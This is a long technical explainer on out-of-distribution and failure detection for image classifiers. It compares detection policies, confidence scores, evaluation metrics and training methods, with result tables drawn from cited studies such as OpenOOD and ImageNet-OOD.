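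Viviers and colleagues' detector, CovariateFlow, doesn't use a classifier. It blurs each picture slightly to get the coarse content, then subtracts the blurred version from the original to get the fine detail. A *normalizing flow*, a type of network that can calculate exact probability densities, learns what fine detail normally accompanies given coarse content. Unusual noise in an otherwise normal scene should stand out. They tested CovariateFlow on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures.

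*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources of shift in medical images: the type of imaging, the part of the body, the viewing angle, image quality, the acquisition protocol, the group of patients and the class of the target, such as a disease. Only the last necessarily adds a new class. For example, a child's chest X-ray looks different from the adult X-rays a classifier was trained on, even if the child has a disease the classifier was trained to recognize.

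The main objection to flagging every change is that it discards correct answers. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured how many would be lost. The table shows the accuracy of three networks on known ImageNet classes. The last column gives the share of renditions that MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures.

| Network | Accuracy, newer photographs | Accuracy, sketches | Accuracy, renditions | Renditions accepted by MSP |
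|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.8% | 59.6% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Flagging every rendition makes sense for the ordinary ResNet-50 if a wrong answer is at least 0.57 times as harmful as discarding a right one. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a wrong answer would have to be more than 7 times as harmful. Even then, MSP couldn't implement the policy for CLIP, because it accepts renditions slightly more often than ordinary pictures.

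How much change should count as a shift is also a matter of judgement. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 pictures by increasing amounts. A ResNet-34's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Rejecting the pictures at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one it prevented.

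### Flag only new classes

In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang and colleagues say that "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels in most machine-learning tasks. Developers expect an image classifier to handle changes in appearance, but it cannot correctly name a class it has no label for. Yang, Zhou and Liu built their full-spectrum benchmarks on the same view.

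This policy supports efforts to make classifiers more robust. If a developer trains a network to recognise drawings, a detector that flags drawings cancels out the improvement. The policy also sets the same test for every classifier with the same class list. A fox, for example, is a new class for any classifier of dogs, cats and horses, however accurate it is.

The objection to classifying these inputs is that the classifier can be wrong even when the class is known. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum ImageNet test, the classifier's accuracy is 54% on the pictures that a detector should accept. A detector with a perfect score would flag every unseen class and accept all of these pictures, but the classifier would still mislabel about 46% of them.

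Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect new-class detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. They ran 18 tests with unseen classes, using nine pairs of datasets and two networks. In most tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on ordinary pictures of known classes. The percentage missed depends on the mix of inputs, because every picture of an unseen class counts as an error that the detector catches. In the batch of 1,000, such a detector catches only 200 of the 450 errors, or 44%.

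A large enough change in appearance can also make the class itself doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog in one of their brightest pictures is still a dog. If a person can no longer see the dog, it makes little sense to require a detector to accept the picture because of its original label.

Confidence scores are also poorly suited to this policy because they don't measure whether an input is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this problem has no simple fix in detectors based on classifiers trained only on known classes.

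### Flag the classifier's mistakes

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real job is to stop wrong predictions, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a stand-in for it. They define a classifier's *scope* as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect monitor accepts the inputs in D_f and flags all others. This task is called *out-of-model-scope detection*, a form of failure detection that includes inputs from unseen classes.

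Averly and Chao argue that a detector should accept the changed-looking pictures that a particular classifier gets right and flag the rest, because real classifiers get some of these pictures right and others wrong. They treat the other two policies as special cases. Flagging any shift is correct if the classifier gets every ordinary picture right and every changed-looking one wrong, while flagging only new classes is correct if it gets every picture of both kinds right.

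*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for saying they want to catch failures while testing something else. It imagines a classifier that separates apes from bears and might receive a blurred ape, an ape of a breed missing from the training set, a meerkat or a house number. Researchers could argue indefinitely about which of the apes count as outliers, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether the classifier named them correctly.

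This approach also changes which training pictures should represent "familiar". Guérin and colleagues tested a detector that draws a box around each class's features and flags anything outside the boxes. A few misclassified training pictures can make a box much larger. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Across all their tests, leaving out misclassified training pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flagged inputs that were errors stayed at about 68%.

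In failure detection, the correct decision depends on the classifier. After the network is retrained, the detector may need to accept a drawing that it should previously have flagged. Viviers and colleagues object that every model then has its own rejection criteria, even on the same data. Averly and Chao see this as an advantage, because the detector should accept more inputs when the classifier is stronger.

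Scoring detectors on how well they separate a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers makes the detectors harder to compare. Suppose one classifier makes 100 mistakes, and its confidence score separates them from correct answers with an AUROC of 75%. A worse classifier makes the same 100 mistakes with the same scores, plus 100 more whose confidence is lower than that of every correct answer. If the remaining correct answers have the same score distribution as before, AUROC rises to 87.5%, although the number of mistakes has doubled.

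Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds. It penalises a system both for making mistakes and for failing to catch them. In their tests, AUROC and AURC ranked two methods differently. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to predict the probability of the correct class. *Monte Carlo dropout* averages the softmax output over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC for catching errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and Monte Carlo dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7, with the values multiplied by 1,000.

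Failure detection is also less useful to someone collecting new classes. In the batch of 1,000, a perfect failure detector flags 450 inputs, and a person would have to sort through them to find the 200 from unseen classes. *ImageNet-OOD* defends new-class detection because systems that learn over time need to know when to add a class. A perfect failure detector also wouldn't warn a hospital about a failing scanner until the classifier began to make mistakes.

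Getting 550 right answers and no wrong ones is also an unrealistic target. In a two-class problem with no unseen classes, a detector that flagged every mistake and nothing else would reveal the correct class of every input, because a flag would mean that the other class was correct. No confidence score can do this when the image itself is ambiguous. The worked case therefore shows the goal of each policy, but an engineer has to choose between imperfect detectors.

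### Choose according to the use

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that the term "out-of-distribution" is part of the problem. Its usual definition, any difference between the test and training distributions, is so broad that researchers may mistake results on limited cases for general progress. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provide a template for researchers to state which shifts their work covers.

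Hong and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work that a shift should count only if it affects something relevant to the task. Under this rule, a cow on a beach is not out-of-distribution for an animal classifier with a cow class, even if every cow in its training images stood in a field. If the task is to name the scene, however, a new background can be the shift the detector should flag.

This rule resolves some disputes but not the one about the scanner. The scanner doesn't affect which disease a patient has, but it may affect whether the classifier recognises it. A hospital might reasonably flag every image from a new scanner until it has tested the classifier on a sample, then start accepting them. The cost formula supports this if the hospital's initial estimate of accuracy is low.

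Engineers can also use separate monitors for separate purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. An input monitor checks whether the picture fits the conditions in which the system should operate. An output monitor checks for uncertain or inconsistent predictions. The paper proposes a monitor for the internal representation, which discards a prediction if the features that normally support it are missing.

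The paper also calls this "out-of-model-scope" detection, but uses the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. They would accept any correct prediction, whereas this monitor would discard a correct prediction that lacked the usual supporting features. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about aircraft landing, keeps Guérin and colleagues' meaning but defines the scope as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate". That definition suits a system that estimates a position, where a small error may be harmless.

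### How the choice changes the rankings

Which confidence score looks best depends on the policy. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on images of wildlife, tissue slides, everyday objects and house numbers, and their tests included corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), across all the tests. MSP or its Monte Carlo dropout version was at or near the top on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes.

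The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks. Lower is better.

| Test | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary | 62.3 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as unseen classes | 226 | 221 |
| CIFAR-10 with house numbers as unseen classes | 429 | 421 |

Max-logit did slightly better than MSP in the two tests with unseen classes and clearly worse in the others. Jaeger and colleagues left out of the unseen-class tests any known-class pictures that the classifier got wrong, so max-logit's small advantage there suggests that it was slightly better at separating unseen classes from pictures the classifier got right.

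Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons may have underrated maximum softmax probability (MSP) because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, very high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. This affected 82% of predictions on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. They used 64 bits in their own comparison.

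Averly and Chao compared five scores on ImageNet classifiers. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was the best at catching misclassified ordinary images on every network, and generally the best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on covariate-shifted images. No score was consistently best at detecting unseen classes.

They also report that the more accurate a network is on changed-looking pictures, the better detectors separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure partly guarantees this result. They use the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of accepted pictures that the classifier got right, with *recall*, the share of its right answers that the detector accepts:

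F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a / (1 + a). On the renditions, that would be 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.93 for CLIP ViT-L/14, even though the detector doesn't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Averly and Chao's choice of threshold has a clearer practical benefit. Most tests set the threshold to accept 95% of all ordinary pictures, including those that the classifier gets wrong. In the batch of 1,000, that means accepting 475 of the 500 ordinary pictures, and the classifier must have gotten at least 75 of those wrong. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ordinary pictures. Since wrong answers usually have lower scores, the threshold can be higher, and the detector then accepted fewer pictures of unseen classes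 with every score they tested on ResNet-50. MSP improved the most and caught up with the newer scores.

*ImageNet-OOD* shows the effect of the policy most directly, because Yang and colleagues used the same pictures and scores for both new-class detection and failure detection. New-class detection counts every picture of a known class as familiar, while failure detection counts only the correctly classified ones. The table shows AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks, and ImageNet-OOD supplies the unseen classes in every column.

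| Score | New-class detection, ordinary pictures | Failure detection, ordinary pictures | Failure detection, ImageNet-C | Failure detection, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 76.1% |
| Max-logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% | 66.4% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Max-logit is 0.7 points better than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points worse at failure detection. On renditions, MSP's AUROC is 76.1% for failure detection and 48.0% for new-class detection. MSP gives each picture the same score in both tests, so the difference is due entirely to which pictures the detector is supposed to accept.

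Yang and colleagues ranked three groups of pictures separately and traced max-logit's small advantage over MSP to misclassified ImageNet pictures, which max-logit ranked as more familiar than MSP did. The two methods ranked the unseen classes almost identically, and MSP ranked correctly classified pictures slightly higher.

New-class AUROC is a weighted average, which explains how this can help. If the classifier's accuracy is a, then

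AUROC = a × AUROC(right answers) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong answers)

where each term on the right compares one group of known-class pictures with the unseen classes. Suppose accuracy is 80%. If MSP scores 88% on the right answers and 47% on the wrong ones, its total is 79.8%. If max-logit scores 87% and 54.5%, its total is 80.5%. These component values are invented to match the reported totals, but they show that a score can improve overall while getting worse at separating right answers from unseen classes.

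Label uncertainty is a likely reason. When a picture could show either of two known classes, the classifier often chooses the wrong one, and MSP falls while max-logit stays high. Yang and colleagues rightly call max-logit's behaviour the opposite of what a failure detector should do. But the high score is correct for someone collecting new classes, because the picture shows a known class.

Not all results favour plain MSP. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across 54 combinations of dataset and network. The detectors' rankings also changed with the aim, but adding ReAct, which caps unusually large features, helped most clearly in failure detection. In *ImageNet-OOD*, by contrast, ReAct reached 65.7% in failure detection on ordinary pictures, 21 points below MSP. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and Guérin and colleagues combined ReAct with MSP. They also set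 each detector's threshold with hindsight to give the best result, which a working system could not do.

### Using two scores instead of one

If MSP is better at catching mistakes and other scores are sometimes better at catching unfamiliar inputs, a system could combine MSP with another score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that accepts an input only if one score passes a threshold for familiarity and another passes one for trusting the label.

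The three sets of dog, cat and horse logits in the first section show why this can help. Only the first set (10, 7 and 6) has both an MSP above 0.9 and an energy above 7. No threshold on just one of these scores would accept that picture and reject the other two.

Li, Sha and colleagues evaluate the pair with two new measures. One of them, DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1), is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can achieve. Unlike Averly and Chao, they define recall as the share of *all* known-class inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly. A perfect detector therefore reaches a DS-F1 of 100% only if the classifier makes no mistakes. Their CIFAR-100 classifier has an accuracy of 77.3%, which limits DS-F1 to 87.2%.

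DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. For each share of known-class inputs that the system might accept, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest error rate among all accepted inputs, then averages these error rates over all the shares. Accepting an input from an unseen class always counts as an error.

The table gives the results, multiplied by 1,000, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer, DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet. Lower scores are better. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the error rate also depends on how many unseen-class pictures each test contains.

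| Scores used | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy alone | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| MSP and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |

On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP reduced the error measure by 21% on far-distribution images and 6% on near-distribution ones. Adding energy made almost no difference, and energy alone was much worse than MSP alone. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that a second score helps a lot with far-distribution inputs but only slightly with near ones.

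Their results with a larger network, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, are more encouraging. Adding ReAct reduced the measure from 168 to 146 (13%) on near pictures and from 48 to 39 (18%) on far ones.

These measures use the best thresholds, chosen after seeing the test results. Adding a second score can therefore never make them worse, because its threshold can always be set low enough to accept everything. For a more realistic check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested them on handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so choosing thresholds without seeing the digits lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it.

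On CIFAR-100, changing the training improved near-distribution detection more than adding a score did. The training method SURE+ blends and distorts training pictures, favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights, and averages the weights over time. With MSP alone, it reduced DS-AURC from 202 to 173 on near-distribution pictures and from 368 to 314 on far-distribution ones. It also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes rather than detecting more of them.

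None of these tests includes known classes with a changed appearance, so they don't show how a two-score system would treat the new scanner's X-rays. The familiarity threshold could reject a drawing or an unusual X-ray before the system checks whether its label is trustworthy. In *ImageNet-OOD*, for example, energy ranked renditions of known classes below unseen classes more often than MSP did. Adding energy as a second requirement could only increase the number of renditions the system discards, unless the engineer also lowered the MSP threshold.

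## Can better scores, training or larger models close the gap?

On ImageNet, the best methods raise a ResNet-50's near-distribution AUROC from 76% with MSP to about 82%, while the best detectors reach 96% on far-distribution images. Training on unfamiliar images does better on CIFAR, but mostly when the test images resemble those used in training, and it can make the classifier worse at recognising known classes when their appearance changes. Training on altered versions of familiar images helps modestly with both problems.

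### Subtracting the effect of appearance

A detector that could measure how unusual a picture looks could make allowance for it. Yang, Zhou and Liu try this with SEM, a score they designed for their full-spectrum test, in which known classes with a changed appearance count as familiar. They assume that a picture's features x combine two independent parts, xₛ for content and xₙ for appearance:

p(x) = p(xₛ) × p(xₙ)

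SEM is the log-likelihood of the content alone:

SEM = log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

They estimate p(xₙ) with their detector based on first-layer statistics, and p(x) with a similar model of the features from the last layers. The log-likelihoods below are invented, for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Picture | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handwritten digit | −10 | −5 | −5 |
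| House number | −30 | −25 | −5 |
| Letter that looks like the training digits | −25 | −5 | −20 |
| Texture | −60 | −50 | −10 |

On log p(x) alone, the letter scores higher than the house number. SEM ranks the house number highest because its strange appearance accounts for most of its low likelihood. But a strange appearance also raises the texture's score, putting it above the letter's.

The table gives average AUROCs from the full-spectrum tests:

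| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near | 36.1% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, far | 54.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Everyday objects, near | 71.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Everyday objects, far | 72.3% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| Chest X-rays, near | 21.7% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, far | 29.7% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM did very well on near-distribution digits and X-rays. Its gain on everyday objects was much smaller and almost disappeared at the standard threshold, where the near-distribution FPR95 was 86.8% for SEM and 88.8% for MSP.

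Subtracting log p(xₙ) also added little to near-distribution detection on the digits, raising AUROC from 87.3% with log p(x) alone to 88.5%. Most of the near-distribution gain therefore came from modelling the features. The subtraction helped more on far pictures, where it raised AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%.

SEM can be a poor choice when familiar pictures all look alike. With MNIST digits as the only familiar pictures, its AUROC against textures was 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for MSP. Against letters, SEM did better than MSP, at 99.5% to 88.8%. SEM's assumption that class and appearance are independent is also doubtful, because a new class usually changes how a picture looks.

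### Looking for small differences within a class

In November 2026, Shin and Kim proposed PLUS, a signal meant to detect small differences between near-distribution pictures and familiar pictures with largely the same features. An engineer can add it to an existing score without retraining the classifier.

The method first trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions in a large collection, here at most 32 out of 6,144. For every known class, PLUS keeps the 16 directions that are most active on average in the class's training pictures. It records the average position of those pictures along the 16 directions, and how much they vary. When a new picture arrives, PLUS takes the class that the classifier predicts and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that class's average, using only its 16 directions. Shin and Kim square this distance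 to get z. After putting both scores on a common scale, with higher values meaning less familiar, they compute

combined score = base score + 0.5 × z

Suppose the dogs in the training set vary a lot along a "fur" direction but very little along a "muzzle" direction. A fox with a slightly unusual muzzle would get a large z, even if its dog features are strong overall.

The table shows AUROC with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data:

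| Network and base score | Near, alone | Near, with PLUS | Far, alone | Far, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 75.9% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-50, ASH | 78.2% | 81.3% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/16, MSP | 73.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| ViT-B/16, energy | 62.4% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| ViT-B/16, Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0% | 81.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

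PLUS improved near AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks tested. Detectors that had started with poor scores gained the most, and the best near AUROC on ViT-B/16 rose only from 80.1% to 81.5%. With MSP on ResNet-50, far AUROC rose more than near AUROC, so the gap between them widened from 9.2 to 10.3 points.

The error remains large with PLUS. The lowest near FPR95 among the 18 detectors was 61% on ResNet-50 and Swin-T and 63% on ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim used OpenOOD's code, so these figures are presumably the reversed FPR95. If so, the best detector on each model would flag about 60% of ordinary photographs when set to catch 95% of the near pictures.

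Combining scores often improves detection by itself, so Shin and Kim also tried adding an existing detector instead of z. On ResNet-50, the existing detector raised near AUROC by 1.9 points on average, compared with 4.8 for z. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that adding a Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks on Textures but did not clearly help on ImageNet-OOD.

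The gain depends on which directions are used. With the Mahalanobis variant MDS++ as the base score on ResNet-50, near AUROC was 74.7% for the base score alone, 74.5% with 16 random directions and 78.2% with the chosen ones. A class's most active directions therefore seem to be a useful guess at where a new class will differ. The sparse autoencoder may not be essential for finding them, since principal component analysis of each class's features did slightly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, though it reached only 76.7% on ResNet-50.

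PLUS is weaker on textures. On each of the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, it lowered AUROC against Textures for nine of the 18 detectors, by at most 1.8 points. Shin and Kim's main tests also don't include known classes with a changed appearance, such as a drawing of a dog. PLUS might make a detector more likely to flag the drawing, because it too could have unusual values along the dog directions.

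### Using the classes below the top answer

Another way to check the label "dog" is to look at which classes the classifier ranks next. Given a picture of a dog, a classifier trained on both wolves and bees should rank "wolf" well above "bee". If it doesn't, the picture may not show a dog. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to make this pattern clearer.

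In *self-distillation*, an ordinary classifier, the teacher, is trained first, and a second network of the same design then learns to reproduce its probabilities for each picture. The PL-KD loss extends this by removing classes one at a time in ranked order, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and comparing the two networks again at each step.

Suppose the teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for horse, while the second network swaps the probabilities for cat and horse. In ordinary self-distillation, this mistake adds 0.08 to the loss. When dog is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the teacher's become 0.8 and 0.2 and the second network's become 0.2 and 0.8. The same mistake now adds 0.83, so training pushes the network much harder to learn the order of the unlikely classes.

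For detection, Denipitiyage and colleagues mainly use LogitGap, which is the largest logit minus the average of the others. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-18:

| Known classes | Near, ordinary training | Near, self-distillation | Near, PL-KD | Far, ordinary training | Far, PL-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 54.5% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
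| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 32.9% | 29.1% |

PL-KD halved near FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed it on the two harder datasets. Ordinary self-distillation accounts for nearly all of the CIFAR-10 improvement, so the ranking added little there. With energy instead of LogitGap as the score, PL-KD raised near FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 55.5% to 57.0%. It changed accuracy only slightly, from a loss of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 to a gain of 1.1 on ImageNet-200.

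Denipitiyage and colleagues also prove, for a simplified classifier, that unseen pictures tend to reverse the usual order of the lower-ranked classes and that self-distillation makes the difference easier to detect. The proof assumes that an unseen picture has some features specific to one known class but none that the class shares with its relatives. A striped texture that passes for a zebra might fit this description. A fox probably doesn't, because it looks like a wolf as well as a dog, so the theory gives less reason to expect an improvement on the closest classes. The theory also doesn't cover covariate shift, which they leave for future work.

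### Training on unfamiliar pictures

Ordinary training never penalises confidence on an unfamiliar picture. *Outlier exposure* adds such a penalty by including a second collection of pictures, the outliers, and training the network to give them equal probabilities for every class:

loss = average of −log p_y over known pictures + α × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ over outliers

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, an outlier adds 2.30 to the second average if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each.

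The table compares outlier exposure with ordinary training in Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 tests. Each cell gives near and far AUROC.

| Known classes | Ordinary training with MSP | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 94.8 / 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 88.3 / 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

For both CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen so that none appeared in the test sets. They still resembled the images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets for CIFAR-100, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the 8-point gain on CIFAR-100 to this resemblance. Detection may not even have improved on the other near set, CIFAR-10. If AUROC on Tiny ImageNet were close to 100%, an average of 88.3% across the two sets would put AUROC on CIFAR-10 at only about 77%.

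The method helped less on ImageNet-200, where the outliers came from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Near AUROC rose by 1.5 points, but far AUROC fell by 1.1. Training with outliers doesn't guarantee a large gain on CIFAR-100 either. The method from *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, which blends outliers with in-distribution images, had a near AUROC of 81.0% there.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and exposed one of them to the same 597 classes of outliers during training. They tested both on known classes with a changed appearance, using STL-10, CINIC-10 and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

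Lower confidence alone doesn't change which class the network ranks first, so the network must have become worse at telling the classes apart on these pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues blame training it to be uncertain about such a wide range of inputs. The network may also have learned to treat anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph as unfamiliar, because the outliers come from ImageNet. That would affect STL-10 and CINIC-10, since all of the first and part of the second come from ImageNet too, but it can't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

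An engineer could instead give the classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 that had two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines. They trained the extra class on pictures of cups and skyscrapers, then showed the network the rest of CIFAR-100. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

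The experiment is tiny, and a real system would use far more than two kinds of outlier. But the failures are exactly the near-distribution cases. To catch a hamster, the extra class would need training pictures of something like a hamster, so the developers would have to know in advance what kind of new animal might turn up.

### Altering the familiar pictures

*Data augmentation* avoids the need to guess at new classes. It alters the training pictures while keeping their labels, so that the network learns to recognise a class in more forms. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered versions of each picture. Zhang and colleagues tested it in their full-spectrum ImageNet benchmark with a ResNet-50:

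| Score | Near, ordinary training | Near, AugMix | Far, ordinary training | Far, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.8% | 63.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| GradNorm | 62.7% | 67.1% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| SHE | 61.2% | 69.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% |

AugMix with SHE reached an AUROC of 69.7%, the best near-distribution result reported in this test. SHE's AUROC was 73.8% in the standard test, and AugMix recovered about two-thirds of what SHE lost when covariate-shifted images were added to the familiar set. AugMix also raised the classifier's accuracy on the full familiar set from 54.4% to 57.5%, so unlike outlier exposure, it helped both the detector and the classifier.

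AugMix also helped in the standard test, raising near AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH. Shin and Kim later reached a slightly lower 81.3% by adding PLUS to ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50. AugMix changes the training and PLUS changes the score, so an engineer could try them together.

Other kinds of augmentation were less reliable. PixMix, which mixes training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, reduced SHE's far AUROC from 83.0% to 77.0% in the full-spectrum test. The gains also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet-200, AugMix raised ASH's near AUROC by only 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training pictures make a network rely more on features that belong to the class and less on incidental details, which unfamiliar pictures may share.

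### Uncertainty about the network itself

A single network can be confident about a fox by accident. Several networks trained on the same dogs, cats and horses might disagree about the fox, and a detector could use that disagreement. Bayesian methods apply the same idea by treating the weights as uncertain and averaging the predictions over many plausible sets of weights. Deep ensembles approximate this average.

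The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement

Suppose one network gives a picture a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat, while another gives the reverse. Their average prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.325, and the difference, 0.368, measures how much the networks disagree. If both networks had given 50% for each, the entropy of the average would still be 0.693, but the disagreement would be zero. Researchers call the average entropy of the separate predictions *aleatoric* uncertainty and the disagreement *epistemic* uncertainty.

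Li, Lu and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement among the sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, not whether a picture is unfamiliar. As the number of training pictures grows, fewer sets remain plausible. With unlimited data, only one would be left and the disagreement would vanish, but the model could still be shown a fox, a class it wasn't trained on. So a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can't be a perfect detector of new classes.

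In one experiment, a Bayesian last layer separated airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With more training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

The argument depends on which weights the training data can determine. If a feature is zero in every training picture, no amount of such data can determine its weight, so a truck that activated the feature could still cause disagreement among networks trained on millions of animals. The argument is stronger for the fox because it mostly activates the same features as a dog, and the training pictures have already determined the weights on those.

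It also concerns a limit that real systems may be far from reaching. More data can improve the features themselves, which Li, Lu and colleagues held fixed. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR tests showed that an ensemble can also help even when its members agree about the new classes, by becoming more confident about familiar pictures.

### Larger models and more training data

A network trained on more kinds of images may have features that separate foxes from dogs, even if the final classifier has no fox class. Li, Lu and colleagues cite *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) among the papers that found better detection with larger models and broader pretraining. Their own results partly support this. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. "Best" is the lowest figure among MSP, max-logit, entropy and energy.

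| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, best | Textures, MSP | Textures, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 66.2% | 52.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 66.3% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 63.1% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 33.2% |

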